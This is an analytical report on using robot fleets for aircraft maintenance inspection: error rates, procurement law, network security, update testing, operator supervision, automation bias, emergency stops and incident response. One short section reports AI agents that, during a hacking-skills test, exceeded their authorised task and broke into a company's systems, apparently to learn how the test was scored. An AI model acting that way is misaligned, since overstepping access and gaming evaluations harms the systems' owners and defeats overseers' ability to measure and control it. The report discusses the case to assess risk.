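The aircraft returns to its base and resumes flying. Behind panel 14, corrosion is already 0.4 mm deep in a frame 2 mm thick, and it deepens by 0.2 mm a year. If nobody opens the panel before the next depot visit in five years, the pit will by then be 1.4 mm deep, leaving 0.6 mm of metal. A hard landing in the fourth year could crack the frame, and investigators would then find a record, with photographs, in which the frame was marked as sound.

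The next depot visit might not catch the error either. If the aircraft stops in the same wrong place, the same model will produce a second clean set of photographs of panel 13, and an inspector may take the match as confirmation.

A cheap remedy is to put a readable mark inside each panel and reject any photograph that doesn't show the right one. The fleet manager could then compare the panel number photographed on the aircraft with the one in the order. This catches photographs of the wrong panel but doesn't reveal corrosion just outside the picture, so the depot would also have to check that the photographs cover the whole frame.

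### AI agents that exceeded their task

In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports on OpenAI agents that had gone beyond their authorised task during a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. These agents had no robot bodies, and the reports aren't evidence that maintenance robots behave this way. The case would apply to a robot fleet only if a general AI agent planned the robots' work and chose its own steps. The agent would also need credentials or network access beyond what the job required, a score it could raise without doing the work properly, and enough freedom to act before a person checked. A scheduler that assigns drones from a fixed list meets none of these conditions.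 Asylon's planned AI-based fleet manager might meet some of them, depending on how much it can decide and what it can access.

### People make these mistakes too

The main argument for accepting some robot errors is that people also miss flaws and cause accidents. On the first aircraft in Mighty's test, the manual inspection found 13 of the 23 known defects. In March 2023, maintainers at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona left a flashlight in an F-35's intake and ran the engine, causing nearly $4 million of damage, according to the Air Force's accident investigation. A depot that rejects every robot with a known failure rate might keep a human process that fails more often.

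This is a good argument, but average failure rates aren't enough to settle the question. If people and robots both miss 1 percent of panels, the people's misses are mostly scattered, while robots that share a model might miss the same important panel on every aircraft. Shared errors are easier to find, though, because once someone discovers the missed panel on one aircraft, the depot knows where to look on the rest.

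The useful comparison is between people working alone and people working with robots, on the same kinds of aircraft. Counting errors in normal work would take too long. If people make one undetected error in 1,000 panels and the robots halve that rate, a conventional trial would need about 47,000 panels in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 40 panels per aircraft, that is more than 1,100 aircraft in each group.

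A depot can learn much faster by planting known faults on retired aircraft, such as artificial corrosion, wrong parts and hidden tools. If people alone find 80 percent of the faults and people with robots find 90 percent, about 200 faults per group would be enough to detect the difference. Testers should assign the aircraft to the two groups at random and not tell the inspectors where the faults are. They would have to count missed faults, false alarms, damage and wrong records, and measure the time mechanics spend helping the robots.

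For both groups, testers should also park some aircraft out of position, move the work stands and change the lighting. If every aircraft were in its usual place, a robot that had only learned where to reach would perform as well as one that could find the panel.

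## Buying, approving and isolating a robot fleet

A depot has the most power over a robot's maker before it signs the contract. Once mechanics rely on the machine, the depot will find it much harder to refuse a bad update or demand a missing manual. Before any robot arrives, the depot therefore needs to settle who may supply the robots, what the supplier has to prove and who can approve the connection.

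### Which suppliers the law allows

The main US measures cover different robots and stop different things.

| Measure | What it covers | What it stops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Security Robotics Act | Ground robots that companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea make or assemble | Federal agencies buying, operating or funding them | Introduced in both chambers in spring 2026 |
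| Fiscal 2027 defence bill, section 163 | Networked humanoids made by companies from the same four countries, or using their software or cloud | The Pentagon buying or leasing them | Passed by the House; Congress still negotiating the final bill in late November 2026 |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act, section 1532 | Certain Chinese and Russian AI systems | Pentagon use | Law since December 2025 |
| FCC Covered List | New models of mobile ground robots made in any foreign country | Import and sale in the US, but not federal purchases | In force since 28 July 2026 |

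The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* would require agencies to stop buying these robots at once and to stop operating them, directly or through contractors, within a year. Congress passed a similar ban on drones in 2023. In *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026), the Washington think tank FDD calls the bill a potentially strong first step.

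The bill would still let the Pentagon use a covered robot for research, testing or counterintelligence if this served the national interest. The Pentagon could also put one to ordinary work if it modified the robot so that it could no longer exchange data with the foreign company, and if the Secretary of Defense found that it posed "no national security cybersecurity risk". Hardly any networked robot could pass a literal reading of that last test, wherever it came from.

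Section 163 applies only to humanoids but covers more of their components and services. The committee's text, reproduced by the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, bars a humanoid if a company from one of the four countries supplies its firmware, AI models or cloud services, or can access or update the robot remotely. Ordinary parts are allowed if they weren't designed specifically for humanoids and don't give such a company access.

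A US-built humanoid might also be barred if its maker created the learned control model by retraining a Chinese company's freely available one. The bill doesn't define how much retraining would be enough for the Chinese company to no longer count as the provider. Its definition of a humanoid requires dexterous arms but not legs, so it would probably include a wheeled base with two arms and exclude a four-legged robot that only carries a camera. In June, Representative Sheri Biggs offered an amendment that would cover Chinese four-legged, wheeled and tracked robots, along with some Chinese lidar (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

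Definitions can also be too narrow. Under an earlier Senate bill, a robot counts as a humanoid only if it can understand commands in ordinary language, so the ban would not cover a robot that took orders only from a fleet manager.

The committee's text of section 163 bans buying, leasing or otherwise obtaining Chinese humanoids, but only under new contracts, so a unit might be able to keep one it already has. Chen, in the South China Morning Post, instead describes the section as a ban on deploying them. Negotiators could still change or drop the section. Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*, says the talks were continuing on 28 November. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

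President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act into law on 18 December 2025, and section 1532 names the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A buyer should therefore ask which AI models a robot uses, even if an American company built the robot.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States. It now refuses to authorise new foreign-made models of what it calls advanced robotic devices, including humanoid and four-legged robots. The rule is "widely understood to target" China, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* by the law firm Morrison Foerster, but it applies equally to robots made in Germany or Japan.

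According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the rule doesn't affect federal purchases or use, so in principle a base could buy a robot that a private warehouse couldn't. Robots authorised earlier can keep receiving updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. A depot that expects to use a foreign robot for longer should ask what happens after that date.

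Some other governments have similar restrictions on Chinese cameras and drone parts, though these rules don't cover humanoids. Britain told its departments in 2022 to stop installing Chinese surveillance cameras at sensitive sites, Australia began removing them from defence buildings in 2023, and India has barred makers of its military drones from using Chinese parts.

Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, companies that sell connected products in the EU will have to meet security requirements from December 2027 and provide updates for a set period, usually at least five years, wherever they make the product. The law exempts products made exclusively for defence, but it would cover an ordinary commercial humanoid that an air force bought.

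### Should buyers ban a country or test the robot?

The best argument for a ban is that a maker who controls the updates can change a robot after it has been tested. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so the government could order a maker to turn even a robot with no known flaw into a spying device years after the buyer tested it.

A ban may also reduce dependence on a rival for spare parts. China has roughly 85 percent of the world market for humanoids, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. In Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*, Representative John Moolenaar accuses subsidised Chinese companies of flooding the market with artificially cheap robots that could bankrupt American makers. This economic argument may justify a trade barrier, but it doesn't show that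 an American robot is secure.

Country-of-origin rules don't address ordinary programming mistakes. The Vision 60 comes from an American company, yet one published flaw let someone on its internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in. A rule based only on where a robot is assembled would allow the Vision 60 but exclude a Chinese robot with fewer flaws.

Depots need both an origin rule and security testing. The origin rule should cover whoever can change or command the robot after delivery. Section 163 does this better than a rule based on where the robot was assembled. Every robot, including those made domestically, should then go through the same security tests.

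The current rules only partly do this. Under the FCC's formal notice (2026), foreign robot makers can apply to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) for an evaluation and a possible exemption. An American maker can sell a robot with the same weaknesses without this evaluation.

Bans should also allow research. Much of what is known about humanoid security comes from people taking apart Unitree's robots. Section 163 would let the Pentagon continue this work in isolated laboratories, provided the robots stay off its operational networks and the Secretary notifies Congress.

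### What to demand before signing

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product's software and their versions. If researchers find a flaw in a video library, the depot can search its lists to find within minutes which robots use that library. Without these lists, staff have to ask every supplier and wait. For a learned control model, the list should also name the training data and any earlier model it was built from.

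The list is less useful against a flaw nobody has published or a mistake in the maker's own code. It wouldn't have revealed UniPwn, because Unitree introduced those errors when it wrote its setup software.

The depot needs independent testers to find those mistakes. They should examine the exact robot and software version that the depot will receive, along with the server, the cloud service and the update process. The depot should choose the testers itself and read their full report. A manufacturer's certificate may cover only its office network. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, for instance, covers how contractors protect sensitive information on their own systems, not whether their products are secure.

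The depot can also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing what two teams find, as it can with two inspections of one aircraft. If one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the teams have probably missed at least 4.

The contract should set how many years the maker will supply security updates and how quickly it must fix a serious flaw. It should also let the depot delay an update, refuse it or return to an earlier version. Many humanoid companies are young and may not last as long as the robots. A depot can ask the maker to deposit its source code and build tools with a third party, which would release them if the company closed. (The depot would still need programmers who could understand them.)

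The contract should have a separate clause on data ownership. The depot should own the photographs and maintenance findings, know where copies are kept and be able to have them deleted. It should also decide explicitly whether the supplier may use them to train models. That permission is hard to take back, because deleting a photograph doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

Under the small-business scheme that funds the Digit project at Warner Robins, a company normally keeps strong rights for 20 years over the technical data and software it develops. This encourages small firms to bid, but it can make it hard for the Air Force to hire a competitor to maintain or extend the software.

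The right to repair matters most when the company's technicians are far away. If a robot breaks down after every 90 days of use on average, and only a technician who visits once a month may fix it, the average wait is about 15 days and the robot is available 86 percent of the time. If depot mechanics could fix it in a day, it would be available 99 percent of the time. The mechanics would need manuals, spare parts, diagnostic software and any codes required for the robot to accept a new part.

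Buying those rights later can take a long time. Section 167 of the House's 2027 defence bill calls for a plan to carry out several GAO recommendations on the technical data needed to maintain the F-35, including one from 2014. It would also require the Pentagon to identify which data rights it needs and estimate their cost. Congress considered broader right-to-repair rules for the fiscal 2026 defence act but left them out of the final version. A depot buying five robots can avoid much of this trouble by asking for the rights while suppliers are still competing.

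### Who approves the connection

A US military computer system normally needs an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official, called the authorising official, accepts the security risk of running it. The official doesn't certify that the system is free of flaws.

Since 2014 the Pentagon has made these decisions under its Risk Management Framework. Staff judge how much harm a breach would cause, then choose and install protections to match. Assessors check whether the protections work. The authorising official then approves the system, with or without conditions, or rejects it. Staff continue to monitor approved systems. An approval often lasts up to three years, during which a robot's software may change dozens of times.

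In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, saying the old process relied too much on static checklists and manual work. The new scheme puts more weight on automation and continuous monitoring. Its five phases are design, building, testing, onboarding (connecting the system and starting to monitor it) and operation.

This should suit a robot fleet better, because a monitoring program can detect a changed file on the day it changes. But it works only if the data the robots send about themselves can be trusted. An intruder with root access can make a robot report the approved software version while it runs another. Buyers should look for a protected chip that checks the software at startup and signs the result, along with network monitors outside the robot.

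The authorising official also has to decide what counts as part of the system. That should include every device and service that can send the robots a command or an update, even if another company owns it. In the five-robot bay, an approval that covered only the server would leave out the robots' Bluetooth radios and the supplier's cloud.

The new scheme also encourages reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts another's security assessment. This could save a second base months of work, but only if both bases use the same configuration. A base that runs its fleet manager in the cloud, for example, can learn little from tests of the same product on a local server.

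In November 2025, the Pentagon published guidance on zero trust for operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment. Under zero trust, a device doesn't get access to other devices just because it is on the base's network. A server checks each robot's identity and whether it has permission for the action it requests. For example, a drone that photographs a wing could upload its pictures but not read the aircraft's full repair history.

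The server can make these checks for a new job or an update, but not for balance corrections, which have to happen on the robot. Designers must also choose what happens when the identity server fails. Refusing all new jobs is usually safe, but refusing a stop command isn't.

Security approval doesn't show that a robot can do maintenance. The engineers responsible for the aircraft must also accept the inspection method, safety staff must examine the physical hazards, and the base must approve the radio frequencies. Retraining the control model may make the inspection evidence out of date without changing the network risk. The depot should therefore list in advance which changes each approver must review again.

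The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, doesn't fill this gap because it excludes unarmed platforms. An unarmed robot that inspects a bomber doesn't need the senior review that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons, even though the robot's mistakes could cause a crash. Mounting a weapon on the same robot could bring it under the directive. It is less clear whether the directive covers a robot that only carries or loads munitions, though explosives-safety rules would still apply.

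### Safety around people and aircraft

Industrial robot arms have well-developed safety standards. The international standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers the arm and the place where it works. A company can put the arm behind a fence, use sensors that stop it when someone approaches, or limit its speed and force so that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone. Other standards cover driverless industrial vehicles. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robotics and relies on its general rules.

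Most of these standards assume that stopping a machine makes it safer. That is true of an arm bolted to the floor, but cutting a walking robot's power can make it fall.

The problem shows up in the distance that a robot has to keep from people. A simplified version of the usual calculation is:

S = vₚ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + ½vᵣtₛ

Here vₚ is the person's speed, vᵣ is the robot's speed, tᵣ is the robot's reaction time and tₛ is its stopping time. Standards commonly use 1.6 metres a second for a person walking. If the robot approaches at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.5 seconds, the distance is about 1.6 metres.

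That distance is enough for a robot that stays upright. If a 1.8-metre-tall robot may fall forward, its head could land 1.8 metres further away, so the distance grows to about 3.4 metres and the area to keep clear grows from 8 square metres to 36. In a crowded bay, mechanics could have to leave whenever the humanoid is working.

The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, including legged ones. Until the standard is finished and there is an established way to test against it, a buyer has to examine the maker's own safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the robot is safe for a particular job. The safety case should cover falls, recovery after a slip, and battery or joint failure. A contract needs more specific terms than "safe around people".

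Even a standard that protects people well might not protect an aircraft. The force limits for industrial arms are based on what a human body can tolerate, but a push that wouldn't hurt a mechanic might still damage a thin antenna. Aircraft engineers would have to set separate limits for the surfaces near each job.

A robot's motors, batteries and electrical contacts can also ignite fuel vapour, so a robot approved for an ordinary warehouse may be unsuitable beside an open fuel tank. A depot could begin with aircraft that crews have emptied of fuel and purged of vapour, and keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

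### Separating the networks

The five-robot bay involves eight systems: the five robots, the fleet server, the maintenance records and the supplier's cloud. If every system can contact every other, there are 28 possible connections. The work needs only seven: one from each robot to the server, and one from the server to each of the other two systems. A firewall (equipment that blocks unapproved traffic) can close the other 21.

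An intruder in one drone would then have to get through the server to reach the humanoid. The server needs more protection because it connects to everything. The depot could separate the server from the maintenance records with a computer that accepts only photographs and findings in a fixed format. Someone who controlled the fleet manager then couldn't use it to browse the records unless they also found a flaw in that computer.

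A firewall can't block a Bluetooth message that travels directly between two robots. Staff should switch off radios the job doesn't need, or remove them if the software switch can't be trusted. Technicians can turn Bluetooth on for setup in a shielded room and turn it off before the robot enters the bay.

The depot should also replace the maker's factory credentials with individual keys that it creates itself, so a leak from the maker's cloud doesn't expose them.

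Some depots may want to disconnect the fleet from outside networks completely. This removes the easiest route for a distant attacker, but someone still has to bring in updates and take out data. The Stuxnet worm reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB drive. An isolated depot therefore needs a clean computer to check everything carried in or out. It also needs a schedule for installing security fixes, or the robots will keep flaws that the maker has already repaired.

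### Signing and releasing updates

Robots could require two signatures on every update, one from the maker and one from the depot. The depot would test each update before signing it, because the maker's signature doesn't show that the update works with the depot's aircraft. An attacker who broke into the maker's systems would then also have to deceive the depot's testers or steal the depot's signing key.

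An attacker could try to reinstall last year's software, which may have a valid signature and a well-known security flaw. But the depot may need to go back to an earlier version if a new one fails. The robots can refuse older software by default and accept a particular old version only when the depot signs a new approval for it.

The next step is to try the update on one robot. The formula from the reliability test also gives the chance of seeing a fault during a trial of T hours, if the fault appears at random once in every M robot-hours on average:

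P = 1 − e^(−T/M)

A 20-hour trial on one robot has a 33 percent chance of catching a fault that appears once in 50 robot-hours, so the depot would release the faulty update two-thirds of the time. Raising the chance of catching it to 95 percent would take a 150-hour trial, or about 19 eight-hour days.

Using all five robots would cut the trial to four days, but it would expose the whole bay to the update at once. Releasing the update in stages is a compromise. In a fleet of 100 robots spread over several bases, one robot could run the update for 20 hours, then five others for 20 hours each. After those 120 robot-hours, the chance of having seen the fault would be about 91 percent. If the depots skipped the second stage and updated the other 99 robots together, the fault would appear about 16 times in their first eight-hour day.

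These figures assume that somebody notices the fault whenever it occurs. If half of its occurrences go unnoticed, as might happen when photographs are saved under the wrong panel number, a 150-hour trial has only a 78 percent chance of catching it. Testers should check a sample of the robot's results against the aircraft itself, as well as watching for obvious failures. As in a reliability test, the trial also has to include the range of work the robot will actually do. Maps, flight paths and learned models should go through the same stages as programs.

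Urgent security fixes make this harder because the old flaw stays open during testing. Nineteen days is probably too long if attackers are already using the flaw. An eight-hour trial has only a 15 percent chance of catching the fault in this example, though it would catch most updates that fail at startup. The depot could cut the fleet's outside connections and switch off the affected radios, give the fix a short trial, and then install it on one robot of each type before the rest. If cutting those connections blocks the attackers' route, the depot has time for the full test.

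## Supervising, stopping and recovering a fleet

Asylon hopes that one operator will run at least five robots at Warner Robins. Whether one person can do this depends mainly on how long each robot works without help and how much help it then needs.

### How many robots can one person run?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed the usual formula in 2003:

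F = (N + I) / I

Here F is the number of robots one person can run, N is how long a robot works acceptably unaided, and I is how long it then needs the operator's attention. If each robot needs two minutes of attention, one person can run five only if each works unaided for at least eight minutes, the time it takes to attend to the other four. If a fault makes N and I both five minutes, the operator can run only two.

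The number of robots one person can keep moving depends on the surroundings and the display as well as the type of robot. In Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004), people competed for prizes by steering up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. On average, they kept 1.46 of the simplest robots moving at once, but 5.11 of a type that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. The second figure rose to 9.09 with fewer obstacles and fell to 3.97 with a smaller display that forced people to scroll. The simulated robots never crashed, so people had less reason to watch them than mechanics would have to watch robots working beside an aircraft.

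Olsen and Wood also found that the formula is incomplete, because the attention each robot needs isn't fixed. With more robots, the operator spends longer deciding which one to help and remembering what it was doing.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats the formula as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. In a mixed fleet, each robot has to work unaided for at least as long as the operator needs to attend to all the others. Suppose the drones and four-legged robots in the five-robot bay each need one minute of attention and work unaided for 15, while the humanoid needs six minutes and works unaided for four. The other four robots need four minutes in total, so the operator can just manage all five but couldn't add another drone. If the humanoid jams a panel and needs 20 minutes, each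 of the others would have to work unaided for 23 minutes, eight more than it can.

Both calculations assume that robots need help only when the operator is free. Suppose instead that each of five robots works for an average of eight minutes and then needs an average of two minutes of help, with both times varying at random. A standard queueing calculation then gives an average wait for help of about two and a half minutes. On average, about 3.2 robots are working at any moment, compared with four if none ever had to wait.

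### What recent tests found

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six experienced drone pilots on a simulated inspection of city buildings. The pilots wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session to ask how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute.

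| Drones | Awareness of drone status (1 = perfect) | Workload (10-point scale) | Points inspected per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

Going from 5 drones to 10 added about 184 inspected points, while going from 10 to 15 added only about 100. With 15 drones, pilots tended to wait for alerts instead of watching the fleet, which is a poor way to catch errors that don't trigger alerts. One licensed pilot called five drones comfortable and said of the largest fleet, "15 I only do in a simulator". Six pilots are too few to set an exact limit, but the drop in awareness between 5 and 10 drones is large.

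*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two trained commanders during a military exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, part of a programme run by the Pentagon research agency DARPA. They worked in shifts, with one commander at a time running a swarm of about 100 drones and ground robots. Software classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 percent of 12,181 workload estimates.

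The commanders mostly gave orders to groups. They could order a search of a building and let software choose the robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that sending one command to several robots reduces the attention each one needs, and cites earlier work in which one operator ran eight to twelve robots. Even a commander who isn't overloaded may miss a robot's mistake, however. Group orders are less useful in a depot bay, where a drone, a four-legged robot and a humanoid may all be doing different jobs. The swarm's robots also cost only about $750 to $3,900 each, so losing a few would not have been a disaster.

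*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a much smaller fleet. A team in an underground robot competition deployed only four robots so that its one supervisor could keep track of them. The supervisor spent most of the time on problems that the robots couldn't solve.

A depot could also divide the work between two people. In *HELP* (2026), a pair supervises twelve robots during training. One takes over robots from a virtual-reality station. The other walks the floor, resets the robots and decides which ones need a takeover. In the five-robot bay, a second person could watch the drones while the operator frees the humanoid from a jammed panel.

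Robots also take time from people who don't operate them. In a simulation of hospital deliveries in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), the staff time needed to help robots rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to 96–100 minutes with four, on a standardised daily scale. Every robot fleet tested had more late deliveries than human staff working without robots. A depot that counts only its console operator's time would leave out the time other staff spend helping robots.

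### When every robot needs help at once

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot arm needed during training and estimated that ten such robots would take up 8.5 to 30.8 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task. If the robots got into trouble independently, two or more would need help at the same moment only about 3.6 percent of the time, even at the highest figure. However, the paper states that its averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts.

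A shared cause can produce many alerts at once, as it did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed the replies.

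City hearings later established that Waymo taxis had stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and that people had to remove about 60 of them by hand. One taxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian-language summary of a Fast Company investigation. Some stopped taxis also blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, a law centre, so people might have had to free them in a particular order.

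Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Another specialist, Missy Cummings, wants regulators to require backup remote operators for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would help, but a depot can't keep five operators waiting in case the lights fail. It would be cheaper to give each robot a safe action to take while it waits, such as backing away from the aircraft and parking.

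### Signing for a robot's work

Before stamping a job that a robot has photographed, the certified employee should check that the photographs show the right aircraft and panel and cover the whole area. The employee should also look at some of the original photographs, including ones the software left unmarked. If the robot touched the aircraft, someone has to check the fasteners and count the tools.

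On critical tasks, the required second person should inspect the part itself, because two people who look at the same photograph will both miss anything it doesn't show.

Rechecking everything by hand would cancel most of the saving, so for less critical work a depot could recheck a sample. Most of the sample should come from panels that the robots marked clean, since that is where missed defects are. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 of these panels hide a missed defect, inspectors would have to recheck 299 of them and find no defects. If they rechecked four panels per aircraft, they would need 75 aircraft.

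The choice of panels matters too, because robots with the same software may get the same panel wrong on every aircraft. Inspectors who pick 4 of an aircraft's 40 panels at random each time have a 65 percent chance of checking the bad panel within ten aircraft, but they are certain to check it if they shuffle a list of all 40 and work through it four at a time. The depot should keep the order secret and reshuffle the list after each round, so that an intruder can't predict which panels won't be checked.

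### Why people trust the machine too much

A person who sees a correct machine result hundreds of times has little reason to keep checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that pointed out events and some without. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to mention, although accurate gauges were in view, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same events.

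People miss more of an automated system's failures when they are busy with other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. While flying, people caught 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it varied. When they only had to monitor the system, they caught nearly all of its failures. An operator supervising five robots is closer to the people who were also flying.

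Experience helps people catch an automated system's mistakes, but not enough to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

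These experiments didn't involve aircraft inspectors, but Mighty saw the same tendency in the two inspectors who worked from marked drone photographs. A depot could have inspectors record their own judgement before they see the software's marks. This takes longer, so it may suit only the critical areas. A depot could also mix photographs with known defects into the normal work, as airport security does with images of weapons in X-rayed bags. This shows how often inspectors miss defects and gives them a reason to keep looking.

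### Stopping a robot safely

An emergency stop should work even when the robot's main software has crashed or an intruder controls it. The usual solution is a button wired to a separate safety circuit that can act on the motors directly. A handheld stop needs its own radio link so it still works when the bay's network is down.

Some robots fall when they lose power, so a depot may need a stop that doesn't cut power immediately. The electrical safety standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, also allows a controlled stop that cuts power only once the machine has stopped, or one that leaves the power on.

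| What the robot is doing | What could happen if the power goes off | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Drone flying above a wing | It falls onto the wing | Hover, move clear and land |
| Four-legged robot under the belly | It collapses, probably without hitting the aircraft | Lie down |
| Humanoid holding a panel | It drops the panel or falls against the aircraft | Keep its grip, lower the panel if the path is clear, then sit |
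| Humanoid on a ladder | It falls, perhaps onto someone | Lock its grip, keep its balance and wait for help |

A humanoid is hardest to stop safely when it is on a ladder. A 129 kg robot like Digit 5 would hit the floor with about 2,500 joules of energy if it fell two metres. Brakes that close when they lose power could keep its hands locked, but the robot may still need its motors to stay balanced. If it stops with 10 percent of a 90-minute battery left, rescuers have about nine minutes before its power runs out, or less if holding on uses more power than usual. Until a maker has tested stopping and rescue on a ladder, a depot should keep humanoids off ladders.

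A jammer could also block a wireless stop command. Engineers can avoid this by having the transmitter constantly send a "keep going" signal and making the robot stop when the signal disappears. But then ordinary radio trouble stops the robot too. If the transmitter sends ten messages a second and 5 percent get lost at random, a robot that stops after three missing messages in a row will stop needlessly about every 14 minutes. If it waits for five, this will happen about every 94 hours, but a robot moving at one metre a second will travel another 20 cm in the extra 0.2 seconds. In a hangar, an aircraft can block many messages in a row, so the depot would have to measure the losses in its own bay.

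### When the stop command is the attack

An intruder who can send a stop command to every robot can disable the fleet with that command alone, and can send it again once the robots restart. One of the flaws in the Vision 60 exposed that robot's emergency stop to intruders. If a technician has to check each robot for ten minutes before restarting it, recovering from a false stop takes 50 minutes of work in a five-robot bay and more than 33 hours in a fleet of 200.

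More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, leaving some passengers stuck inside for up to 90 minutes (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). The cause was still unknown at the time of the report, so the incident isn't evidence of a false stop command, but such a command could have the same effect.

Anyone in the bay should be able to stop the robots near them with a button and no password, since a mechanic with a hand caught in a gripper can't type one. A command that stops robots at several bases should carry a digital signature. If false commands do arrive, a base should be able to cut itself off from their source and restart its own robots. Restarting should always be harder than stopping, because somebody may be reaching into the machine.

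### Unexplained traffic at 09:00

Suppose the five-robot bay has the network separation described earlier. At 09:00, a monitor outside the robots raises an alarm because one of the four-legged robots is sending data to an unknown internet address. The firewall should have blocked this, so either somebody set it up wrongly or the data is leaving through the server. The cause could be an intruder, a fault or an update that switched on a crash-reporting tool.

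The operator first parks all five robots clear of the aircraft. If a robot ignores the command, the operator uses the handheld stop. Parking or stopping the robots may warn an intruder, and an investigator might prefer to watch quietly for a while, but that is unsafe while robots are moving beside people and aircraft.

By 09:05, security staff have disconnected the suspect robot from the server, and the server from the supplier's cloud and the maintenance records. Work in the bay stops. The depot should decide in advance who can order these steps, because the aircraft is due back on Friday and someone will object to the delay.

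Technicians leave the robot and the server switched on because their working memory may hold an intruder's program, its connections and its keys, which could be lost when the power goes off. The robot's battery lasts about 90 minutes at most, so they connect the robot to a charger with no data link. They also move it to a shielded room because it could still reach other robots over Bluetooth after its Wi-Fi is cut. They isolate the other four-legged robot separately because it runs the same software.

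Investigators copy the robot's memory and storage, the server's logs and the firewall's records. They calculate a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that anyone can later check it for changes, and record who has handled it. They also compare the clocks, because if the robot's clock is four minutes slow, the robot will appear to have acted before the server sent the command. They don't log in to the robot with an administrator's password, because an intruder could capture it.

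The depot then cancels every key the robot held. The other robots can keep their keys if each has its own, unless the server is also compromised. If all five share a Wi-Fi password, the depot has to change it on all of them. New keys should go only onto clean machines, or the intruder may read them too.

By the afternoon, the logs show that the robot first contacted the unknown address 12 days ago. Since then the bay has inspected four aircraft, and one has gone back to its base. The depot tells that base straight away and lets engineers decide whether the aircraft can keep flying. The belly and wheel-well pictures from this robot are in doubt, and if the intruder reached the server, so is every other result from those 12 days.

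Inspectors first recheck every critical area that nobody else has checked. They look at the aircraft itself, since an intruder could have altered the photographs. They can then recheck a random sample of 59 of the remaining areas. If they find no altered results, the depot can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the remaining areas are affected.

Meanwhile, people inspect incoming aircraft by hand. At two aircraft a week, this would take about 33 extra hours of labour, if the difference between the methods is as large as it was for the second aircraft in Mighty's test. The depot also needs lifts, harnesses and inspectors who are still in practice. A depot that normally inspects one aircraft in ten by hand will have all three, and those inspections also provide a regular check on the robots.

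Technicians rebuild the server first, because a compromised server could infect the robots again. They then erase each robot's storage and install signed software by cable from a clean computer. Restoring a backup made after the break-in would also restore the intruder's code, and an earlier backup might still have the flaw that let the intruder in. Malicious code can also survive in the firmware of a camera or motor controller. If technicians can't check that firmware, they should replace the part.

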